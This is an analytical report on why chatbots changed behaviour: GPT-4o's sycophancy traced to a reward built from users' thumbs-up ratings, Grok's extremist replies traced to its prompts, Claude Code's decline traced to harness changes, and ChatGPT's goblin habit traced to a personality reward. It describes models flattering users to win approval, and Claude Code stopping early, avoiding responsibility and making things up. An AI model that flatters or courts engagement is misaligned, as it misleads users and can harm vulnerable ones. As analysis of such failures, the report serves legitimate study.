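The flattering answer wins only in the last row, where the two changes are combined. An engineer who tested each change separately would see the frank answer win both times. Undoing either change would fix the combined version, so it makes little sense to call either one the real cause. OpenAI describes an interaction of this kind, but its numbers aren't public.

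In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) thought OpenAI had probably trained a reward model to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model would have learned from single answers rather than pairs, which he called unusual but possible.

When one person compares two answers, that person's mood affects both equally and cancels out, which doesn't happen with single votes. If people in a good mood press thumbs-up more often and also tend to have cheerful conversations with ChatGPT, the reward model may learn to score cheerful wording higher, even though the votes came from the mood. The voters are also a self-selected group. Lambert could see why a frustrated user would press thumbs-down, but had long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up.

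Lambert also quoted John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thought that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings nearly always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a reason to enjoy praise for it that a hired rater lacks.

OpenAI's explanation supported part of Goedecke's guess. If the company was right, user ratings did play a role. But he had described them as a permanent part of how developers train chatbots, which couldn't explain why ChatGPT changed in April. He later added a note saying the most interesting part of the longer post was that OpenAI hadn't previously used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for reinforcement learning.

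Goedecke and Willison were right to be suspicious of memory. Parakhin described developers who deliberately trained for flattery so that users wouldn't take offence, while OpenAI said only that memory sometimes made the effects worse. OpenAI's post didn't mention Arena. It listed "usage patterns" among what OpenAI measured in A/B tests, but not among its reward signals, so it didn't support the claim that OpenAI had directly rewarded longer conversations.

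### Why the update passed its tests

Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities and personality, safety tests, A/B tests with a small number of users, and sessions in which experienced staff talked to the model. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured it, so an over-friendly model could do well on all of them.

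OpenAI's A/B tests with real users measured almost the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' preferences between two answers, and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn more of them in a test, whether its answers got better or just more flattering. An A/B test is more informative when the model wasn't trained on the same kind of feedback.

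The tests may have accurately measured what users liked. Goedecke pointed out that the programmers complaining on Twitter weren't typical ChatGPT users, and thought it plausible that the average user loved the validation. A test that compares averages can also miss serious effects on a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such users, too few to noticeably change an average.

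According to OpenAI, some of the staff who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of these testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes the warning differently. It drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidates for the April update in slightly different ways and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A version that staff came to call HH did best in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

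Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and objected. One member said it felt off because it went too far in prolonging conversations and praising users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal hands-on testing, but then OpenAI's post understated how well some staff understood the problem before launch.

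The Times account adds a step that OpenAI's explanation leaves out. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Because HH did well on this measure, OpenAI selected for return visits when it picked HH from the candidates, even if it never used them as a reward. Some of the flattery in the released model could have come from this choice, but we can't tell how much because OpenAI hasn't published anything about how flattering the other finalists were.

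Lambert had argued in May that the flattery was a mistake in training and testing. People who train chatbot behaviour at several companies had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". This is consistent with the Times article, since engineers can train a model without thinking about retention while the managers who decide on its release look at return rates. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company pays attention to whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

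### The March version was sycophantic too

The rollback restored a version from late March, known inside OpenAI as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of the last couple of updates Altman had complained about. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

Other evidence indicates that the problem began before HH. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Goedecke wrote in April that people had been mocking the flattery of OpenAI's models for months. Two weeks after the rollback, Futurism's *Sycophancy R Us* found little evidence that OpenAI had fixed anything.

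If OpenAI first used the thumbs signal in HH, it could have caused the increase in flattery from GG to HH, but not the flattery that GG already had. OpenAI's account covers only the increase. In neither post did OpenAI measure that increase or tell users that the restored model had the same problem in a milder form. In the first post, it described the older version as having "more balanced behavior".

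### How new was the thumbs signal?

Willison was surprised in May 2025 that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs data this way before, since it had been collecting the data for years. OpenAI's two posts are not quite consistent on this point. The first described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how the company taught its models to apply its rules. The second, published three days later, called it an "additional" reward signal introduced in the April update.

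The posts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in some other way, such as to pick example answers for supervised fine-tuning or to find topics where the model did badly, and then made them a separate reward in April. But if GG's training already included a reward based on these ratings and OpenAI only increased its weight or rebuilt it, then "additional" was misleading. Neither post gives enough detail to tell which happened.

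Later reporting suggested that the thumbs signal was less of a departure for OpenAI than it had seemed. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), a December Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey, describes how OpenAI had trained on its customers' choices. In the full text, which Low reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), people involved in the training say that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day. OpenAI distilled their choices into a training signal, a method staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

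OpenAI was already training heavily on user signals before GPT-4o came out in May 2024. Early versions trained this way showed little improvement in science or reasoning on the company's internal tests, but one that OpenAI entered anonymously on Arena did far better than expected. After that, engineers kept relying on user signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. One person who worked on the model remembered a "wow" bump in daily users.

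So OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on what users liked nearly a year before HH. Side-by-side choices also have the weakness Schulman described, because the person choosing is usually the one who asked the question. These choices could help explain why GG and perhaps earlier versions were flattering, but not the April jump in flattery, unless OpenAI also gave them more weight in that update.

The article also makes Goedecke's point about leaderboards more plausible. OpenAI watched Arena closely, and in a December 2025 memo Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals" and said the company should be at the top of Arena. As with the Llama 4 variant, though, there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained this update on Arena votes.

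### What the rollback could and couldn't test

ChatGPT became less flattering when OpenAI rolled back from HH to GG, but this was a weak test of OpenAI's explanation because the rollback removed the thumbs signal, the memory changes, the fresher data and every other difference between the two models at once. OpenAI had also just changed the system prompt, and the version that Pliny recorded after the rollback still contained the new instruction against flattery. The improvement users noticed that week therefore reflected changes to both the model and the prompt.

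Two further training runs would have given far more evidence about the thumbs signal's effect. In the first, OpenAI would retrain HH without the thumbs signal and change nothing else. If the resulting model flattered much less than HH, the signal would be necessary for at least part of the increase. In the second, OpenAI would add only the thumbs signal to GG's recipe. If that model flattered much more than GG, the signal would be sufficient to cause some of the increase by itself. OpenAI's account suggests that the first run would show a clear drop in flattery and the second perhaps only a small rise.

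OpenAI may have had much of what it needed for such a comparison. It said that engineers had tested the individual changes before combining them, so it presumably had a model with the thumbs signal but none of the other changes. That model "looked beneficial", but the company wasn't yet testing for sycophancy. It could later have measured how often each of these models flattered users, but if it did, it never published the results.

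The Times account suggests that staff did investigate along these lines. On the Monday after the release, teams met in a war room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, examined what had gone into HH, and concluded that the training had given too much weight to ChatGPT exchanges that users liked. That conclusion is more definite than OpenAI's public wording, and it comes from people with access to the training records. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't describe what the teams measured, and "too much weight" could refer to the thumbs reward, the side-by-side choices, or the selection of conversations used as training examples.

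### What has come out since

OpenAI has said little more about the April training. According to Schechner and colleagues' article, the company adjusted its later training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, by OpenAI's count, the new model reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds.

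That reduction fits the idea that user feedback had too much influence, but doesn't test that idea, because GPT-5 was a new model with new training and OpenAI was by then also checking for sycophancy before release. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether or how it carried out the instruction in Altman's December 2025 memo. If it did increase its use of user signals afterwards, it did so without repeating the sycophancy of April 2025. Digital Trends cites work by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. More use of user signals without renewed sycophancy would suggest that a reward based on user feedback doesn't have to produce a sycophantic model when other signals and tests restrain it, which agrees with what OpenAI said about its primary signal.

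OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Lawyers for the victims allege that the model put engagement ahead of safety. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Such records could show how much weight the thumbs signal had and what the war room found.

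Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) describes complaints about a chatbot designed to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it. No court has ruled on these allegations, which, as reported, concern ChatGPT's design in general and don't identify a particular reward signal.

OpenAI's explanation therefore remains a stated cause. It is much more specific than Zuckerberg's remark that Meta had tuned a model for Arena, because OpenAI named the signal and described how it might have interacted with other changes. Employees who spoke to two newspapers also supported the broader claim that training on users' approval made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and OpenAI had little to gain from inventing an explanation that blamed its own training. The narrower claim, that a new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings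 helped turn GG into HH, depends on the company's early, hedged assessment. Outsiders who saw only the flattery could reasonably guess that users' approval had shaped the model, but they could not tell whether it had done so through thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices, or a decision to release the candidate that brought people back most often.

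## Changes traced to prompts and settings instead of training (July 2025 to April 2026)

In July 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, a widely used AI product changed noticeably, and some people suspected the model or its training. Each time, the developer traced the change to instructions or software around the model. The reverse happened during the week of the GPT-4o rollback, when outsiders blamed the system prompt for flattery that OpenAI attributed to training.

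### Grok's change of tone

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began posting extremist replies, and xAI paused it that evening.

Outsiders could read at least some of Grok's instructions. In May 2025, Grok had brought up a South African political controversy in reply to questions about baseball. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on (Czopek, 2025). Over the weekend of 4 July, the company added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI linked Grok's rightward tilt to the new prompt. Experts who spoke to Czopek thought the instructions and the X posts in Grok's training data had probably both contributed to the extremist replies.

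xAI gave its own explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. To find the harmful ones, xAI's engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what changes. They named three instructions. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. Together these made Grok go along with a thread even when the thread was hateful. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech reprints.

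People who blamed the prompt were right about the kind of cause, but they blamed a different line from the ones xAI named. Training on X posts may have given Grok the material for such replies, but it doesn't explain why they started overnight. xAI didn't publish the results of its ablations, so the only evidence for the cause it named is its own statement.

The New York Times tested the broader political shift by putting 41 political questions to Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Its reporters used the API, which lets programmers send requests directly to a model. With the prompt of 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. A version without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers. These results are evidence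 that the prompts caused the political tilt, but the test did not cover the outburst on 8 July.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. The user describes a task, and the model makes a series of tool calls, which are requests to read or edit a file or to run a command. The software around the model, often called a harness, controls what the model receives each time, including the system prompt, the earlier conversation and a setting for reasoning effort.

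From early March 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April) attributes the complaints to three changes in the harness.

| Change | In effect | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Seemed less intelligent |
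| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits reached sooner |
| System-prompt line limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back, but most kept the default.

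The bug came from an attempt to reduce processing. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so on later turns the model has a record of why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the harness deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. Claude continued working with less and less of that record. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing their stored copy of the conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some users ran out of their allowance early. The company called stale sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the explanation, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

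Anthropic introduced the length limit with Opus 4.7, which is wordier than its predecessor. The company had worked on the wordiness in training, and it also added a line to the system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final answers at 100 words, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit.

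That makes the length limit a tested cause, although the 3% refers to performance, not style. Anthropic didn't name the evaluation or give its margin of error. A team that tests many lines on many evaluations will see some drops of this size by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop. Anthropic also wrote that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it might be harmless in other prompts. Anthropic explained how the lower effort and the deleted reasoning caused problems, but didn't report how much each had hurt users' work. Those are stated causes, though a bug in code is less open to interpretation than a reward signal.

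According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), one Reddit user found brevity instructions still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user got better results with a script that countered five bad habits. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the user had blamed those habits on both the prompt and training, and the script countered all of them at once.

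### What users blamed

Before the post-mortem, much of the speculation was that Anthropic had deliberately weakened or "nerfed" Claude to save money or free up computing power for its next model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). A critical report on GitHub drew more than 2,200 reactions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026), and a thread about it, Hacker News' *Issue*, received 1,309 points. These figures measure interest in the complaint, but nobody seems to have counted how many users blamed the model itself and how many blamed a setting or a hidden limit on their subscription.

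Some of the evidence that the model had weakened was poor. On 12 April the company BridgeMind said that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its hallucination benchmark, and called this proof. According to VentureBeat (2026), the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. The date also doesn't fit Anthropic's explanation, because Anthropic says none of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April.

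Other users cited an outside tracker that rated Claude Code's performance as "Nominal". But one of the benchmark's co-authors noted on Hacker News that the tracker apparently ran only 50 tasks once a day. With 50 tasks, the standard error of a daily score can be as high as 7 percentage points (√(0.25/50) ≈ 0.07). Averaging over the four days when the length limit was active would reduce this to about 3.5 points, which is still too large for the tracker to reveal a 3% drop.

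Anthropic's first responses made people more suspicious. Staff said the company had disclosed the lower effort setting and never degraded its models to cope with demand. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes users who felt "gaslit" by weeks of such replies and who, after the post-mortem, still suspected that a shortage of computing power was to blame. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but maintained that the problems had specific technical causes.

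### Laurenzo's audit

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed the GitHub report on 2 April, three weeks before the post-mortem. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from her team's work on compilers and graphics drivers. Claude produced the analysis from these logs. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted a copy as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

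| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit also estimated how much the model reasoned. Anthropic had begun to hide the reasoning text in March, but each block still included a signature whose length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning in 7,146 blocks where both were visible. The estimated median length of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters per block to 720 by late February.

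Anthropic's findings supported the audit's main point that Claude Code had got worse. The lower effort setting fits the shallow reasoning in March. Interruptions nearly doubled again, to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, between 24 March and 1 April, a period that includes the first week of the deletion bug. The two sides also agreed that the model's weights weren't the problem. On Hacker News, the report's author blamed a hidden limit on the subscription plan rather than the model, and Laurenzo thought the "raw model" was still capable of its earlier work.

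The timing fits less well, because most of the decline in reads per edit came before 4 March, when the first of Anthropic's three changes took effect. The ratio fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 3.2 in the week of 23 February, and then to about 2 by late March.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had offered a possible reason in his reply to Laurenzo. On 9 February Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which Opus 4.6 decides how long to reason. Cherny later read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all run at high effort, and wrote in a comment posted as bcherny that the model had made things up on exactly the turns where it hadn't reasoned at all. Anthropic's post-mortem doesn't list this problem. It is also hard to classify, because adaptive thinking is a setting that users can turn off, but a model's judgement of when to reason presumably comes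 from training. Turning adaptive thinking off helped some users and not others, and Laurenzo's team had found no combination of effort settings that fixed the problems.

Part of the early decline may have come from changes in how the team worked. The audit's percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the good period, compared with about 15,000 from 8 to 23 March. Between the two periods, the team went from running one to three sessions at once to running more than ten, spread over ten projects. Reads per edit also varied widely within the good period, from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second. One of the audit's most quoted results is that a script for catching Claude trying to stop early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Vanik wrote the script in response to those incidents.

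The audit also concluded that quality fell because Anthropic had started to hide the reasoning, and that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. Anthropic's account supported neither conclusion. Cherny said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and the audit's own estimate of reasoning length was slightly higher after the change (about 600 characters) than just before (about 560). The audit found low points in reasoning length at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, but reasoning was longer on average during working hours than off-peak, the opposite of what the team had expected. Anthropic denies that it lowers quality to manage demand, but outsiders can't check this.

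### Telling a prompt from the weights

The most direct check is to send the same request to the model through the API, without the product's system prompt or its handling of the conversation. If the new behaviour disappears, the weights are probably not the cause. The New York Times tested Grok this way. Anthropic says its three changes never affected the API, and one Hacker News user noticed no difference with Claude in another coding tool, Roo Code, while colleagues on Claude Code complained. But others saw the same faults in tools such as GitHub's Copilot. A user at Amazon, who reached Opus 4.6 through Amazon's own service, thought it had been "very post-trained to hack something together" and went back to Opus 4.5. Anthropic's three causes would not explain that complaint, so the guess about training could be right in that case.

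Server bugs can also change an API's answers when the model's weights haven't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs on its servers that August and September, one of which put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Requests sent directly to Anthropic could have produced these errors. Cloud services run by other companies didn't have that bug, so comparing providers would have exposed it.

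Published prompts can show a change in the instructions, but not a change in an effort setting or a caching bug. Old code can also add unexpected instructions, as the Grok case shows. A new prompt may also restrain a habit that came from elsewhere, as with GPT-4o's flattery. In July 2025, the newer Grok 4 sometimes answered "What do you think?" by searching for Musk's opinions. xAI attributed this to the model's own reasoning but corrected it by changing the prompt (Willison, 2025). OpenAI later used a prompt to curb mentions of goblins in its coding tool Codex.

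The date of a change also helps show whether training caused it, provided the developer gives new weights a new name. According to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. The lower effort and the deletion bug both arrived between model releases, which suggested that training wasn't the cause. This check is much less reliable for ChatGPT because OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name.

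The length limit appeared on the same day as Opus 4.7, so relying on dates alone would have been misleading. Users who upgraded that day got new weights and a new prompt together, but those who stayed on Opus 4.6 in Claude Code got only the new prompt and could have compared that week's answers with the previous week's.

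## How a reward for a nerdy personality spread goblins through ChatGPT (November 2025 to April 2026)

In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT users were sharing sentences it had written, such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", one of several examples in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). On 29 April, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributed the chatbot's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal for "Nerdy", an optional personality that few people used. OpenAI had also attributed GPT-4o's flattery to a reward signal a year earlier, but this time it published measurements.

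### From GPT-5.1 to the Codex prompt

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

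These are relative increases, and OpenAI's text gives no absolute rates. If one answer in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before the launch, a 175% rise would bring that to 2.75 in 10,000, which hardly any user would notice. OpenAI didn't find the figures especially alarming at the time.

A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures much more often, and this time OpenAI checked which users were seeing them. ChatGPT let people choose a personality, and each choice changed the system prompt. The prompt for Nerdy described a "playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports, from one of OpenAI's charts, that goblin mentions under Nerdy were 3,881% higher with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2. They rose by 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional.

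OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. GPT-5.5, released in April, never had it, yet mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed immediately, and the company added a line to the agent's instructions to suppress the mentions.

OpenAI published those instructions on GitHub, where users found the line. It told GPT-5.5 never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's question. Willison (2026) reprinted the line on 28 April. It appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Altman joked that GPT-6 would have "extra goblins". OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

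### What the investigation ruled out

OpenAI first looked at where the mentions came from. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response elsewhere (66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7, compared with 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.34).

OpenAI argued that if the model had picked up an internet trend, the goblins would have been spread more evenly. That seems right, but a reward isn't the only possible explanation for their concentration under the Nerdy personality. At least two others are possible: people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, and a prompt that asks for playful language will produce more playful metaphors. However, under the same personality, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins about 40 times as often as GPT-5.2. Unless OpenAI rewrote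 the prompt or the interests of Nerdy's users changed drastically, most of that increase must have come from the model.

OpenAI suspected the part of training that teaches the model to follow personality instructions. It used Codex to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

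Both groups of answers came from the same tasks, so the result can't be explained by goblins turning up in tasks where every answer scored well. It is also unlikely to be chance. If the signal were unrelated to creature words, answers containing them would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI didn't say how many datasets it examined, but there must have been at least 21, because no smaller number gives a share that rounds to 76.2%. Even with only 21 independent datasets, chance would produce higher scores for those answers in 16 or more datasets just 1.3% of the time.

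The percentage doesn't show how much higher the scores were, or why. Answers with goblins in them were probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. OpenAI could have tested whether the word itself raised the scores by replacing "goblin" with a plain word such as "problem" in the same answers and scoring them again, but it reported no such test. The habit could grow either way, because training also reinforces words that merely accompany a rewarded trait. But the difference matters for fixing it, because if the signal favoured playfulness in general, a developer who removed only the goblins might soon see another creature replace them.

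The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't obviously explain the goblins that other users saw. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training in samples with the prompt and in samples without it. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, a rise from 2% to 6% with the prompt would go with a rise from 0.03% to 0.09% without it. (These figures are invented, as OpenAI's text gives only the comparison.)

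This is strong evidence that the prompt wasn't the only cause, because a prompt can't affect samples that don't include it. The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused both increases is weaker. Another signal in the same training run could have raised both rates, although OpenAI's comparison of reward signals would have to have missed it.

The equal proportions also don't match what happened in the product. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose about 40-fold under Nerdy and less than fourfold under Friendly, and they fell under two other personalities. But one comparison follows a model during training, while the other is between two finished models that ran under several prompts. A prompt for brisk, professional answers would also suppress playful metaphors even if the underlying habit had grown. OpenAI's post doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

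Finally, OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and found many examples that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. That distinction matches the definition in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which calls an expression a verbal tic when it keeps recurring with little connection to what the text needs to communicate. By this definition, "frog" isn't a tic in answers about ponds, even if it appears often.

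### The loop from reward to fine-tuning data

OpenAI described a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in its rollouts, the answers it writes during reinforcement learning.
4. OpenAI uses some of those rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model learns from the examples and becomes still more likely to use the word.

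In step 4, the habit can spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The reward depended on that prompt, but if OpenAI reuses a rewarded answer as an SFT example without the prompt, the model learns to use the word without it. OpenAI added that the same can happen when developers reuse such answers in preference data.

The loop can also make the habit grow from one model to the next. In an invented example, a model trained on fresh data starts out mentioning goblins in 1 of every 10,000 answers, and the reward doubles each model's starting rate. The developer trains three models with the reward, then a fourth without it. The table shows each finished model's goblin mentions per 10,000 answers.

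| Model | Fresh SFT examples each time | SFT examples written by the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| First, with the reward | 2 | 2 |
| Second, with the reward | 2 | 4 |
| Third, with the reward | 2 | 8 |
| Fourth, without the reward | 1 | 8 |

With fresh examples, the habit doubles only once and disappears when the reward is removed. If examples are recycled, the habit doubles with every model and stays at its highest level even after the reward is gone. Real SFT data come from many sources, so a real habit would grow more slowly, but removing the reward alone would still not eliminate it.

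This can explain how GPT-5.5 kept the habit without the personality. OpenAI had begun training the model before it found the cause, and the SFT data already contained goblins. OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning also included the Nerdy reward. If it did, the model could have learned the habit from both the data and the reward, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

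The recycling step has the least published evidence. OpenAI reported "many" examples but gave no count, and it didn't say how many came from rollouts that the Nerdy reward had favoured. It also didn't compare GPT-5.5's data with the data for a model that lacked the habit, although any large collection of conversations would contain some mentions of goblins.

The loop also doesn't explain where the first goblins came from. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a word that the model already writes occasionally. OpenAI acknowledged that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The model could easily have learned a few such metaphors from ordinary text, since engineers have long used "gremlin" to mean an unexplained fault.

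### Why a habit spreads beyond its prompt

A language model uses the same weights under every system prompt, so training that makes "goblin" more likely after one prompt may also make it more likely after others. The size of this effect depends on the prompts. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on the effect that were partly inspired by OpenAI's goblins.

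The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on a wide range of questions whose answers all included the word "goblin". Each training run used a single system prompt, and the researchers then counted how often the model mentioned goblins under that prompt and under others. The habit was mostly confined to the training prompt when that prompt described a playful mentor, but it spread to other prompts when the training prompt was generic. After training with the playful mentor prompt, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others on average. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under the others.

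Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the helpful manner a chatbot adopts when it has no special instructions. They propose that this persona also influences the model's answers when a prompt assigns it another role. Training under a prompt close to the default would then change the model's behaviour everywhere, while training under a more unusual prompt would mainly affect the role that prompt assigns.

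To test the idea, they measured how much a prompt changed the model's average internal activations before any goblin training. They did this for 15 prompts and four behaviours, including sycophancy and very short reasoning. The more a prompt changed the activations, the less the trained behaviour spread. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so the size of the change is a useful but imprecise predictor of spread.

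This suggests that a habit trained under OpenAI's elaborate Nerdy prompt should stay mostly within Nerdy. The 78-fold difference between Nerdy and other responses fits, but the parallel rise without the prompt fits less easily. Another experiment in the paper suggests a reason. The researchers first taught a model to mention goblins under its default prompt, then repeated the training under a different one. The gap between the training prompt and the others averaged 63.5 points without the earlier round and only 4.8 with it.

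Something similar could have happened to OpenAI's models. If one model's SFT examples taught it to mention goblins in ordinary conversations, later rewards under the Nerdy prompt might have strengthened a habit that was already general. The experiment makes this plausible, but it used small models, and every training answer mentioned a goblin. ChatGPT mentioned goblins rarely, and OpenAI says the habit began with a reward rather than examples to imitate.

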